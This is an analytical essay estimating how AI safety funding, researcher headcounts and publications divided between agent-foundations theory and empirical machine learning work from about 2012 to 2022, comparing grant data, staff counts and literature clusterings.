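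MIRI's $3.75m is 9% of the 2017 total, or 28% without the OpenAI grant. The 2017 total probably includes some strategy and policy grants, as the dataset's 2016 total does, so MIRI's share of strictly technical grants was somewhat higher in both cases.

Counting the full $30m OpenAI grant as safety research would overstate safety funding, while leaving it out would assume that none of it paid for safety. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work. But Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art in AI research. At $10m a year, the grant was also nearly four times the $2.60m that Farquhar forecast for safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and CHAI together in 2017. If a tenth of the grant paid for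 safety, MIRI's share for the year would be 23%.

### MIRI's income after 2018

Before 2018, an outsider could get a fair idea of what MIRI's budget had funded by looking at its papers. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it was pursuing new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default. The new work included software engineering as well as theory, and MIRI was recruiting engineers for it. Agent foundations research continued, partly in public. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new research had made too little progress and said it was looking for other strategies.

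MIRI's income is therefore a poor measure of funding for agent foundations after 2018. Its accounts give the total, but the division of staff between theory and engineering isn't public. Publications don't show it either, because they leave out private results. The money shouldn't be counted as funding for empirical machine learning safety, since MIRI's engineers weren't necessarily training or testing machine learning systems.

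Most of Open Philanthropy's $14.6m in support for MIRI falls in this later period. The 2019 and 2020 grants total $10.4m, and about two of the three years covered by the 2017 grant also came after the announcement. If MIRI spent the 2017 grant evenly, about $12.9m, or 88% of the total, paid for work in this period.

Excluding OpenAI, the share of the grants in the table that went to agent foundations depends mainly on a guess about how MIRI spent its later money. The share is 18% if all of that money went to agent foundations, 10% if half did and 2% if none did. The 2% figure is certainly too low, because MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations work. The true share could be almost anywhere between 2% and 18%, and better data on grants wouldn't narrow that range.

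### Barnes's classification by research agenda

For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), Thomas Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's grants, kept those with the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and removed the ones for policy. He gave each remaining grant a topic, such as interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), and grouped the topics into five clusters: empirical, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. He classified most grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors.

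Barnes's written findings cover 2022 to 2024. Leaving out evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, he found $62.1m in funding for 2022 and $43.4m for 2023, and projected $10.8m for 2024. He reports theory only in charts, and none of his main findings is about it. He classes it as "direct" safety research, along with interpretability, robustness and other work meant to make systems safer today, rather than as an investment such as training or forecasting.

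The grants themselves allow a rough estimate of theory's share of funding in 2022. The clearest case is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, which mostly did conceptual and mathematical work about machine learning systems. Its two grants came to $1.5m, or 2% of Barnes's total for the year. Four other grants, worth $5.05m, went to a training programme called SERI MATS. MATS stands for "Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars", although the programme also trained people for experiments. Only one of the four grant titles, for a grant of $2.05m, spells out the full name. Someone sorting by title might therefore count that grant as theory and the other three as training, which would raise theory's share to 6%. Counting all four as theory would raise it to 11%.

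Even the highest of these figures is small, and very little of the money can have gone to agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy made no grant to MIRI that year and the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work was about learned systems. The two largest technical grants were $14.5m for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems and $10.7m to Redwood, which together make up 41% of Barnes's total.

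That total also includes work that isn't technical safety research in the usual sense. Open Philanthropy made 47 grants on AI risk in 2022, worth $72.3m, including $13.3m to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a study of trends in AI and their effects. Barnes seems to have counted that grant, because the others add up to $59.0m even with policy included, which is less than his $62.1m. Removing it would raise the Alignment Research Center's share only from 2% to 3%.

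### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of three other funds that supported AI safety in this period, makes small grants on risks to humanity's future, many of them to individuals. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, against $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. That can support one theorist for a few months but won't pay for a laboratory, so the fund may have supported proportionally more theory than the larger funders did. But it was too small to have much effect on the overall division between theory and empirical work. It has given about $10m to AI safety since 2017, including $4.3m in 2023, which leaves less than $6m for 2017–2022, or under $1m a year, even if all of it went to theory.

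Some of that money also appears in Open Philanthropy's records, because Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. That year, Open Philanthropy filed a $7.8m grant to the fund's parent organisation, Effective Altruism Funds, under community growth rather than AI, so adding the fund's grants to Open Philanthropy's AI grants does not count that grant twice.

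The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Estimates of its AI safety grants differ widely. The 2026 dataset counts $43m for 2020–2022. An overview of AI safety funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, updated in January 2025, puts the total at about $53m since 2019, including $30m in 2023, which leaves no more than $23m for 2019–2022. The dataset's figure is probably higher because it uses the fund's yearly totals for all causes. The fund's recipients included Redwood and Ought, both of which ran experiments. Its grants for agent foundations could be very small. Orthogonal, a group working in that area, received $55,000 in July 2023, shortly after the period.

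The third was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November when FTX went bankrupt. It gave AI safety an estimated $32m between February and August, according to the forum overview. The clearest theory grant was $1.5m, or 5% of that estimate, to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for "alignment theory research". Redwood received $6.6m, and Ought received $5m to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

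These figures are the amounts the fund promised, and recipients may not have kept all of the money. The bankruptcy process required the return of many grants made after 11 August 2022, and the fund may never have paid some of the earlier ones. The named AI safety grants in the 2026 dataset total only $18.7m, and Levine's share of that would be 8%.

### Total funding

The forum overview combines the grants of the main funds and subtracts Open Philanthropy's payments to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. By its count, annual funding grew by an average of about $13m a year, but the overview doesn't separate funding for theory from funding for experiments.

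The total depends on what counts as funding. The overview's chart leaves out a $665m cryptocurrency gift that FLI received in 2021. The gift was more than eight times the $81.7m that the 2026 dataset gives for Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year, which probably includes some governance work. FLI could not have spent that much on safety research in a year, so including the gift would have made every other recipient's share meaningless.

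80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40m on AI safety in 2019. MIRI's yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 were 14% to 19% of that amount, compared with 28% of all spending in Farquhar's figures for 2016. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and part of MIRI's 2019 budget paid for its undisclosed engineering, but the decline fits the trend in Farquhar's estimate.

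Most of these totals leave out research inside companies, which was a large omission by the early 2020s. The overview estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company in London, together cost $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m. It multiplies a guess at each team's size by the typical salary, then doubles the result to cover other costs. The estimate is for about 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46m to AI safety. Including company spending on that scale would lower theory's share considerably, since most of these teams worked with machine learning systems.

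The doubling rule is based on the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood's were 3.3 times. An experimental group needs computing power, and Redwood may have had other costs that MIRI didn't. At these ratios, if a field paid the same total wages to theorists and experimenters, theory would account for only 33% of its spending.

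## Headcounts by organisation and research agenda

Counting people rather than money avoids the problem that an experimenter can cost several times as much as a theorist. But few organisations publish how many of their staff work on safety, so most headcounts rely on guesses about each group's size and what its members did.

### Four groups at the end of 2016

Farquhar's 2017 post on the AI Impacts website gives group sizes as well as budgets. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Farquhar thought that DeepMind probably had the second-largest group, with three to four FTEs, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. The notes in his spreadsheet suggest 1.5 for OpenAI and 0.5 for Google Brain.

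If DeepMind had 3.5 researchers, the four groups had 12.5 in total, 56% of them at MIRI. Given the ranges in the post, MIRI's share could be anywhere from 50% to 64%. Its share of the four groups' technical spending in Farquhar's spreadsheet is similar, at 53%, because the cost he assumed per company researcher was not much more than MIRI spent per fellow.

With so few people, the share depends on how one or two of them spent their time. The spreadsheet's note on OpenAI reads "Maybe PC full, and 50% DA". The initials fit Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the backflip experiment. DeepMind's late hiring also affects the share. Farquhar's spending figure for DeepMind in 2015 would pay for about 1.3 researchers. If DeepMind had only that many for most of 2016, MIRI's share over the year was about 68%.

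MIRI's 56% share of the headcount is calculated without academics, who received about $1.22m of technical spending in 2016. Farquhar didn't estimate how many people this paid for. At $200,000 per full-time researcher, it would pay for six people and lower MIRI's share to 38%. At $100,000, a more plausible cost for a doctoral student or junior researcher, it would pay for twelve and lower MIRI's share to 28%. MIRI's share of the headcount could therefore have been well below its 39% share of technical spending.

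### McAleese's count for 2022

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives the most detailed headcount for the end of the period. McAleese listed organisations that work on reducing existential risk from advanced AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had. He used staff pages where he could and asked some employees directly. For DeepMind and OpenAI, he also counted the people who wrote their safety publications.

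His list adds up to 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance and other non-technical research, which he rounded to 300 and 100. He gave a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, adding up the lowest plausible figure for every group to get the bottom and the highest to get the top. The true total would reach either end only if he had erred in the same direction about nearly every group, so the range is probably too wide, at least for the groups he listed.

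MIRI has 10 of the 277 researchers, or 4%. The largest entry on the list is a group of 80 "other" researchers, including independent researchers, students and people in training programmes. To find them, McAleese took everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months and removed those who worked at a listed organisation. A reader had objected to an earlier version because many of the forum's most prominent authors already appeared under their employers.

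McAleese didn't sort these 80 people by type of research. His example of an independent researcher is John Wentworth, whose work on how different minds form similar concepts is mostly theoretical. Agent foundations would make up 11% of the whole list if a quarter of the 80 worked on it, and 18% if half did. The uncertainty about this entry is therefore greater than MIRI's entire contribution to the total.

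Other estimates from 2022 were lower. One forum post put the number of full-time technical researchers at 100 to 200, and another put it at about 150. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested about 100, up from about 30 in 2017. He later told McAleese that this was a quick guess that left out the last year of growth, and he adopted 300 instead.

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing existential risk from AI in 2022, including both technical research and governance, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,500. The estimate drew on AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and organisations in AI safety, and a reader of McAleese's 2022 post thought the estimate had no other source. 80,000 Hours later averaged three estimates, one of which used McAleese's list with small changes to the categories, so the later figure's agreement with McAleese's is weaker evidence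 than agreement between two independent counts would be. 80,000 Hours separated technical research from governance, but not theory from experiments.

### Projecting staff back in time

McAleese published a new count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), with about 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The technical list has 70 entries, each with a founding year, a staff figure and a single category such as "agent foundations" or "interpretability". Since it covers organisations founded as early as 2000, it seems possible to calculate the agent foundations share of staff for any year by counting only the organisations that existed then.

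The first half of the table below does this for the list as McAleese first published it. The second half uses the data behind a growth model in his 2022 post and counts MIRI as agent foundations. The model's staff figures predate his corrections to the main list, so its 2022 total is 237 rather than 277.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 list, constant staff** | | | | | | |
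| All technical researchers | 51 | 56 | 108 | 134 | 154 | 406 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Agent foundations share | 20% | 18% | 9% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| **2022 list, steady growth** | | | | | | |
| All technical researchers | 12 | 19 | 25 | 54 | 107 | 237 |
| MIRI | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| MIRI's share | 67% | 51% | 43% | 23% | 13% | 6% |

The two halves give similar shares for 2022 but very different ones for earlier years, mainly because McAleese changed his assumption about growth. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero researchers at its founding to its current size. In 2025 he used each organisation's current headcount for every year since its founding. Applying linear growth to the 2025 list raises the agent foundations share for 2016 from 9% to 25%. The rest of the gap in that year comes from differences between the lists,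 including the 2025 list's larger figure for DeepMind and smaller one for MIRI.

DeepMind is the clearest example of the problem. The company was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers on the 2025 list, so the constant-staff method gives it 30 in 2012, more than half of the field. Farquhar's spreadsheet lists no safety spending at DeepMind even in 2014. Removing those 30 people raises the agent foundations share in 2012 from 20% to 48%.

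The Future of Humanity Institute accounts for another 10 of the 51 researchers in 2012, although Farquhar classed its work as strategy. Excluding them too would make the share 91%. MIRI's count of 10 is too high, since it had only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014. The 2012 column therefore describes organisations that later did safety research, rather than the people doing it in 2012.

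The 2016 column has the same defect. Nearly half of its 108 researchers belong to five groups whose founding the list dates to that year, including 15 people at OpenAI, where Farquhar counted one and a half. Another 15 belong to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, and nine people on the list belong to Jacob Steinhardt's group. In his 2022 post, McAleese had described the founding dates for Krueger's and Steinhardt's groups as rough guesses.

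Readers thought the early totals looked too high. One who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people had been researching existential risk from AI, compared with more than 50 on the list. McAleese agreed that the list's total was too high and that its count of 30 for DeepMind in its early years was probably too many. If DeepMind had 1.3 researchers, as Farquhar's spending figure implies, the list's total for 2015 would be 27, which fits the reader's recollection. MIRI's 10 would then be 37% of the total.

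The steady-growth figures look more realistic, but they aren't measurements either. A straight line gives DeepMind four safety researchers in 2014, when Farquhar recorded no spending, and eight in 2016, when he counted three or four. It also gives MIRI about 11 researchers in 2016 instead of seven. The resulting 43% share is fairly close to MIRI's 39% share of technical spending, partly because the model overstates headcounts at both MIRI and DeepMind.

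The field's estimated growth also depends on the growth assumption. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of technical researchers rises eightfold in the first half of the table and nineteenfold in the second. Agent foundations grew in both cases, so its share fell because other areas grew faster. Farquhar's spending figures show the same pattern.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upward. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had already worked on safety for years, his current total may also be too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had both added organisations and changed the growth assumption. The upward revisions therefore don't all come from people he had previously missed.

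### One category per organisation

The 2022 column is the most reliable part of the 2025 list for this period, because the staff figures are only three years out of date. It still contains some clear errors. For example, Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, appears twice, with 10 and 40 people, and McAleese called the second entry a mistake. Removing either entry leaves the agent foundations share between 4% and 5%.

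Apart's figures also show how much an organisation can change in three years, since McAleese put it at four people in 2022. He put Anthropic at 15 that year, compared with 40 on the 2025 list. The 2025 list implies 129 more researchers in 2022 than his original count of 277, and these two organisations account for 71 of them.

The agent foundations total for 2022 consists of 10 people at MIRI, two at CORAL and five at Dovetail Research. Dovetail probably shouldn't be included. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that the researchers behind Dovetail made up two full-time equivalents in 2024 and described their work as still in its early days. Without Dovetail, the agent foundations share falls to 3%.

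The 2025 list also has no general entry for independent researchers. These 80 people made up 29% of McAleese's original count, and they may have been more likely than laboratory employees to work on theory, since theory needs little money or equipment. If so, leaving them out understates theory's share. The two lists give the same figure of about 4% for 2022 partly because neither classifies independent researchers by topic.

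McAleese put all of each organisation's staff in one category, which hides any mix of work within an organisation. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, for example, although Anthropic also did other safety research. MIRI's 10 staff count as agent foundations researchers throughout, including the years when it employed engineers on undisclosed projects. The largest category, "miscellaneous technical AI safety research", includes the Future of Humanity Institute and the MATS training programme as well as companies. McAleese described this category as mostly empirical, so it probably includes some theorists.

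A broader definition of theory raises the total only slightly, to 35 of 406 people, or 9%. It adds the Alignment Research Center, an academic group working on cooperation between AI systems, an interdisciplinary research programme called PIBBSS, and Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher who studies brain-like AI. The true figure was probably higher, because the count is missing some independent researchers.

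McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. Readers thought he had counted too few people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which would make the agent foundations share too high. Other errors run the other way, so the 4% share could be too high or too low.

### Counts by research agenda

The Shallow reviews, an annual series that began in 2023, count people by research agenda instead of by employer. An agenda is a line of work with a common aim or method, and several organisations may contribute to it. Counting by agenda is better for comparing theory with empirical work because one laboratory can have people doing both. The 2023 edition describes the field only a year after the period covered here.

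The paper gives staff estimates for 16 of the 18 agendas in its main theory section, which add up to about 70 full-time equivalents. Its estimates for the rest of the field add up to about 430, excluding the training that AI companies do to make ordinary products follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Theory's share on this count is 14%. Including the excluded work, which the paper puts at roughly 1,000 people, would reduce that share to 5%.

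Agent foundations is a smaller part of the theory total. About 20 to 30 FTEs, or 4% to 6% of the field excluding product training, worked on subjects such as formal models of agents, corrigibility and how agents form concepts. Another 22 worked at two groups that study cooperation and conflict between advanced agents. Their work included decision theory, a topic on MIRI's 2014 agenda. Counting them as agent foundations would raise its share to between 8% and 10%.

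These percentages are rough because many agendas have no staff figure and others overlap. For example, the estimate of 80 people working on interpretability covers several companies, and teams at some of those companies are also counted separately. Removing the duplicates would raise theory's share, while adding the missing figures for experimental agendas would lower it.

The 2024 review gives ranges for most agendas, usually "1-10" or "10-50". Each entry is based on only about an hour's work and public information. Nine of the theoretical agendas resemble agent foundations, and together they total between 12 and 66 FTEs. Evaluations and interpretability each had more than 100 people. Agent foundations was therefore smaller than either area, but the figures are too imprecise to give a useful percentage.

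*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 people worked on improving the behaviour of existing models through training, compared with more than 1,000 in 2024. It's unlikely that half of these people left in a year when the field as a whole grew. Both figures are minimums, and they depend on how much ordinary product development is counted as safety work. That choice can change the estimated size of the field by more than the total number of theorists.

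The 2025 review also lists publications and posts under each agenda, with 10 under "agent foundations", 44 under sparse coding (a method for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts) and 57 under attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models. The whole theory section has 65 entries, which would be 8% of the review's roughly 800 links, although some items appear more than once.

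This figure is low partly because the listings favour work that is easy to find. The *Methodology* describes them as mostly capturing "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people could already turn into a paper. Early theoretical work may take years to reach that stage. The listings also contain mistakes. AE Studio, a software and design consultancy with its own safety team, found that three of its entries in the 2025 review had invented titles, although the links were correct.

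The growth of the reviews is a poor guide to the growth of the field. The first contained about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. The *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and at that rate 200 links would have grown to only 288 in two years. Most of the increase must therefore come from a wider search, and the authors acknowledged that they had looked harder, in particular by searching systematically for academic papers.

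### Asking researchers about their work

Surveying researchers on how they divide their time could avoid much of the guesswork. The 2024 review lists a survey of alignment researchers among AE Studio's work, but a survey from that year is too late to measure the balance between 2012 and 2022, especially since MIRI had by then moved from technical research to policy.

Farquhar's informal conversations with company researchers come somewhat closer to a survey of the period, but he wanted to know how much safety work they did rather than what kind. Their answers are therefore more useful for estimating the size of the company teams than the balance between theory and experiments.

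### Academics who don't call their work AI safety

All of these counts begin with people or organisations that identify with AI safety. In 2020, Gavin Leech, who later worked on the Shallow reviews, argued that such counts left out a large contribution from academic work. Farquhar had deliberately excluded this work because he found it hard to judge how much of it was relevant or to find out what it cost.

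McAleese's lists have the same gap. One academic safety researcher told him he was counting people at AI safety organisations, and that many others did similar work without using the label. The researcher accepted that some employees of safety organisations do other jobs, but expected the people McAleese had missed to outnumber them. In the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations.

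The usual reply is that most of this academic work wasn't aimed at the same risks. A researcher who makes image recognition more reliable may want to prevent car accidents, and the method may not help with an AI system that deliberately misleads its operators. Counting every such researcher in full would greatly overstate how many people were trying to solve the safety field's central problems.

One compromise is to weight each researcher by the relevance of their work. Suppose that 1,000 academics worked on the reliability of machine learning in 2022, in addition to the 277 people on McAleese's list. Counting them all fully would reduce MIRI's share from 4% to 0.8%. If a tenth of their work was relevant, they would count as 100 people and MIRI's share would be 2.7%. The number of academics and the one-tenth weight are both invented, but they show that MIRI's share depends heavily on a judgment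 about relevance, which can't be made from a list of staff alone.

The same rule would have to apply to theory. Philosophers study decision theory, logicians study self-reference and economists study how agents with different goals interact, but few of them would call this AI safety. If 100 such people worked on problems close to agent foundations and a tenth of their work was relevant, they would count as 10 more researchers. This would raise the agent foundations share in the example from 2.7% to 5%, slightly above where it started. Including academia lowers the theory share only if the relevant work in universities was more heavily empirical than the work inside the safety community. That is likely for 2022, when machine learning was a very large academic field, but less certain for 2012.

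## Papers, forum posts and recorded events

Publications are public, so counting them takes less guesswork than estimating budgets or staff. But theorists and experimenters tend to publish in different places, and no count covers all of them equally well. Foundations work makes up 35% of the technical literature in one count and about 1% in another, partly because the first count consists mostly of forum posts and the second includes only conference papers.

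### Sorting articles by their wording

The higher figure comes from Kirchner and colleagues. They collected text from many sources, including blogs, books and interviews, but analysed only the Alignment Forum, up to March 2022, and arXiv, where machine learning researchers post preprints. They hoped software would find the field's natural divisions without relying on anyone's opinion of what those were.

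They began by feeding each article's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so they used the opening paragraphs instead. SPECTER turns each text into a list of 768 numbers that serve as coordinates, and texts with similar content end up close together.

They then ran k-means, a standard method for dividing points into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centres on the map. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. More groups generally bring the articles closer to their centres, so the researchers looked for the point at which adding another group made little difference, and settled on five.

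The program doesn't name the groups, so the researchers worked out what each one was about by looking at who had written the most articles in it. They called the largest group "alignment foundations", and its leading authors included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. The researchers then compared each group's name with its most common words. For alignment foundations, these include "decision theory", "counterfactual" and "utility function". A chart in the appendix labels this group "agent foundations".

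The next table gives the size of each cluster and, in the last column, the total number of articles by its five most prolific authors. These totals are maximums, because an article that two of the five wrote together counts twice.

| Cluster | Articles | Share of all | Share without governance | Top five authors (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | 35% | 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | 24% | 25% |
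| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | 21% | 13% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | – | 18% |

"Tool alignment" concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, and "agent alignment" concerns systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues regarded both as applied research. Value alignment, which they regarded as theoretical, deals with human preferences and how to make AI systems respect them. Foundations and value alignment together make up 59% of the articles outside governance.

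The foundations cluster doesn't match agent foundations exactly. The researchers defined it as work on formal and conceptual foundations for alignment research, which could include a conceptual post about neural networks. Much of the work on value learning, one of the six topics on MIRI's 2014 agenda, probably went into the value alignment cluster instead.

Even so, 35% is far above the 4% of technical researchers whom McAleese placed at MIRI in 2022. Part of the gap arises because the cluster sizes count articles from all years, including the early ones when MIRI was a large part of the field, while McAleese counted people working in 2022. Kirchner and colleagues plotted each cluster's share by year but did not give the figures. They described foundations research as the historical origin of the field, which suggests that its share of new articles in 2022 was below its share of the whole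 collection.

### Forum posts against preprints

The choice of sources also raises the foundations share. Most foundations articles appeared on the Alignment Forum, while the two applied clusters leaned towards arXiv. The forum accounts for 2,138 (75%) of the 2,845 articles listed for the two sources. If every foundations article were a forum post, foundations would make up 46% of the posts and none of the preprints. The combined share therefore depends on how many articles the researchers collected from each source.

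The compilers knew their collection was missing preprints. The number of preprints in it dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept increasing. They had started from a 2020 bibliography and added later papers by hand, so they suspected they had overlooked recent work.

To find more alignment papers on arXiv, researchers trained a classifier to tell 707 alignment preprints from 1,679 other papers that those preprints cite. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. It also rejected nearly all of a sample of quantum physics papers, though that is a much easier test. They then ran the classifier on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With these included, the number of preprints grew as quickly as the number of forum posts.

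The researchers found that the original clusters kept their places on the map after this addition, but they didn't publish new cluster sizes. If none of the added papers belonged to the foundations cluster, its share of all articles would fall from 31% to 13%. The true figure would be higher, because some of the new papers probably did belong there and others weren't about alignment. Still, searching one source more thoroughly could have cut that share by more than half.

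Kirchner and colleagues left out some sources, including 479 articles they had collected from MIRI's website and 49 from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research. Adding these sources could raise or lower the share. The team thought a strong bias unlikely because authors often also post or announce such work on the Alignment Forum.

The five clusters also contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the paper lists from its two sources, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The foundations cluster's share would be 22% if all 356 were errors in that cluster, and 35% if they were all errors in other clusters.

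The list may instead be missing some preprints. The two applied clusters contain 1,160 articles, so even if they included all 707 listed preprints, the other 39% would have to be forum posts. That is possible, but the researchers said that applied work tends to appear on arXiv, which would fit better if the collection had more preprints. In that case the 31% figure would still be correct.

### A few prolific authors

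Five people wrote up to 45% of the foundations articles. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote 154, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and an author who posts as "Diffractor" 44. They wrote up to 14% of the whole collection, although five people would be less than 2% of the 277 technical researchers on McAleese's list.

Authorship in the tool alignment cluster is much less concentrated. Its most prolific author, Jacob Steinhardt, wrote 20 articles, and its top five authors account for at most 13% of the total.

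Armstrong alone has at least 239 articles in the collection, because he is also among the leading authors on value alignment, agent alignment and governance. Leaving out all of his articles would lower the foundations share from 31% to 28%. Most estimates of money and staff use MIRI as a stand-in for agent foundations, which can miss work done elsewhere. Armstrong, who was based at Oxford, and Wentworth, who worked independently, wrote 211 of the foundations articles.

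### Counting papers by their motivation

Kirchner and colleagues started from a bibliographic database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in December 2020 to help donors compare organisations. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel explained that they looked for research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI with a very large effect on society. They divided this research into technical safety and "meta safety", which covers subjects such as forecasting and governance.

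The researchers included a paper if concern about transformative AI had directly motivated it and if it helped with the problem. The paper didn't have to mention that concern, because some academics avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. The researchers left out papers they thought someone would probably have written anyway.

This rule favours theoretical work over empirical work that contributes equally to safety. Few people would study decision theory for advanced AI unless they were worried about such systems, and Riedel and Deibel generally included papers of that kind. They described research on adversarial examples as typical of work that would have happened anyway, since it also matters for existing products.

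The database was close to complete only for formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed about 360 of these. The other 570 or so items were older, less formal or from elsewhere, and coverage of them was patchy. The database included only 106 Alignment Forum posts, about 11% of its contents, because a post had to be well known in the community to qualify. In the later collection by Kirchner and colleagues, which included nearly everything on the forum, posts make up 75% of the listed articles.

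The table below shows how many technical safety items the database contains for its last two years.

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from all authors | 92 | 82 |
| All items, including blog posts | 125 | 161 |

Output fell by 32%, fell by 11% or rose by 29%, depending on the row. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall in formal papers. The pandemic might have reduced conference papers, but conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year. Organisations may not yet have reported their latest publications, but that should also have affected both kinds of work. The rise in the last row is no more reliable, because the selection of blog posts was haphazard.

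The technical category doesn't separate agent foundations from machine learning, so these totals don't show the share of either. By 2020, MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research, and according to Riedel and Deibel, all of its papers from that year in the database had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. They dated a preprint by its release but changed the date once a journal published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, therefore counts as work from 2020.

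By this count, MIRI released no new formal papers in 2020, the year Open Philanthropy awarded it $7.7m. An estimate of the agent foundations share for that year would be very high if based on grants but close to zero if based on new MIRI papers.

### The dispute over Dan Hendrycks's papers

Jacob Steinhardt objected to the motivation rule as soon as the database appeared. He pointed out that the database included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on the reliability of machine learning systems, but not another with four times as many citations. The main difference he saw was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought the database underrated junior researchers outside well-known organisations.

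Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were very borderline. He thought they would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI, so they shouldn't qualify. He added the missing paper for the time being but expected to remove it at the next review. When Steinhardt answered that about half of DeepMind's papers would also have to be removed, since they covered nearly the same topics, Riedel agreed to drop most of them.

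Steinhardt then imagined that a small group at MIRI had studied how to verify neural networks and that few academics had noticed. He expected that the group's papers would reliably qualify. In reality, verification became a busy academic subject because some early papers from outside the safety organisations found promising methods, and those papers were now at risk of exclusion. It seemed odd to him to leave out research because other people had found it useful enough to continue.

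Riedel replied that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either. But he conceded that they might get in, because MIRI would openly state their connection to transformative AI and he wasn't expert enough to judge it himself. He was willing in principle to include early papers that had started an important line of work, but neither he nor Deibel had the technical knowledge to recognise them, and the database was a side project.

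The balance between theory and experiments depends in large part on how strictly the motivation rule is read. Kirchner and colleagues list Hendrycks as the second most prolific author in tool alignment, with 17 articles, just behind Steinhardt. A stricter reading would remove many articles like these but few from the foundations cluster.

### Reading the papers of each organisation

Riedel and Deibel also drew on the annual reviews of a donor writing as Larks, who since 2016 had read safety organisations' papers and compared them with the organisations' budgets. These reviews depend on one person's judgment, but they reflect what the papers contain, which a simple count doesn't.

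Farquhar's spending figures don't show how far MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda displaced its work on agent foundations. Larks had expected a partial change of direction, but in the 2017 review reported less of one than MIRI's announcement had suggested. Most of MIRI's published work in 2017 was still agent foundations research that nobody else was likely to do. That favours the higher estimates of the agent foundations share, at least for 2017, although published papers don't show how staff spent all of their time.

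Larks discussed six MIRI papers in that review and thought three of them mainly explained earlier ideas more clearly. One was an easier version of *Logical Induction*, and another was *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In a count of publications, an original result and its later explanations would appear as separate pieces of research.

The same review shows that paper counts are a poor guide to spending. It discusses six papers from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which works on strategy and on risks other than AI, and which spent about $117,000 in 2017, a sixteenth of MIRI's $1.9m. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Larks thought had an impressive list of publications that year, asked to be left out of the analysis, so totals by organisation drawn from the reviews are incomplete.

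MIRI told Larks that some of its main achievements in 2017 were posts on agentfoundations.org, a forum for its line of research. Larks gave no credit for these because they looked like unfinished work and outsiders would find them hard to evaluate. MIRI's formal papers alone made 2017 look like a weaker year than 2016, but its research might have been speeding up if the forum posts were counted.

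These posts may also affect the count by Kirchner and colleagues. If the Alignment Forum took over posts from the older forum when it opened in 2018, most of them would fall into the foundations cluster. The paper doesn't mention a transfer, and its dates don't show whether one happened. It puts output in 2017 at fewer than 20 articles a year, so it could include very few older posts under their original dates.

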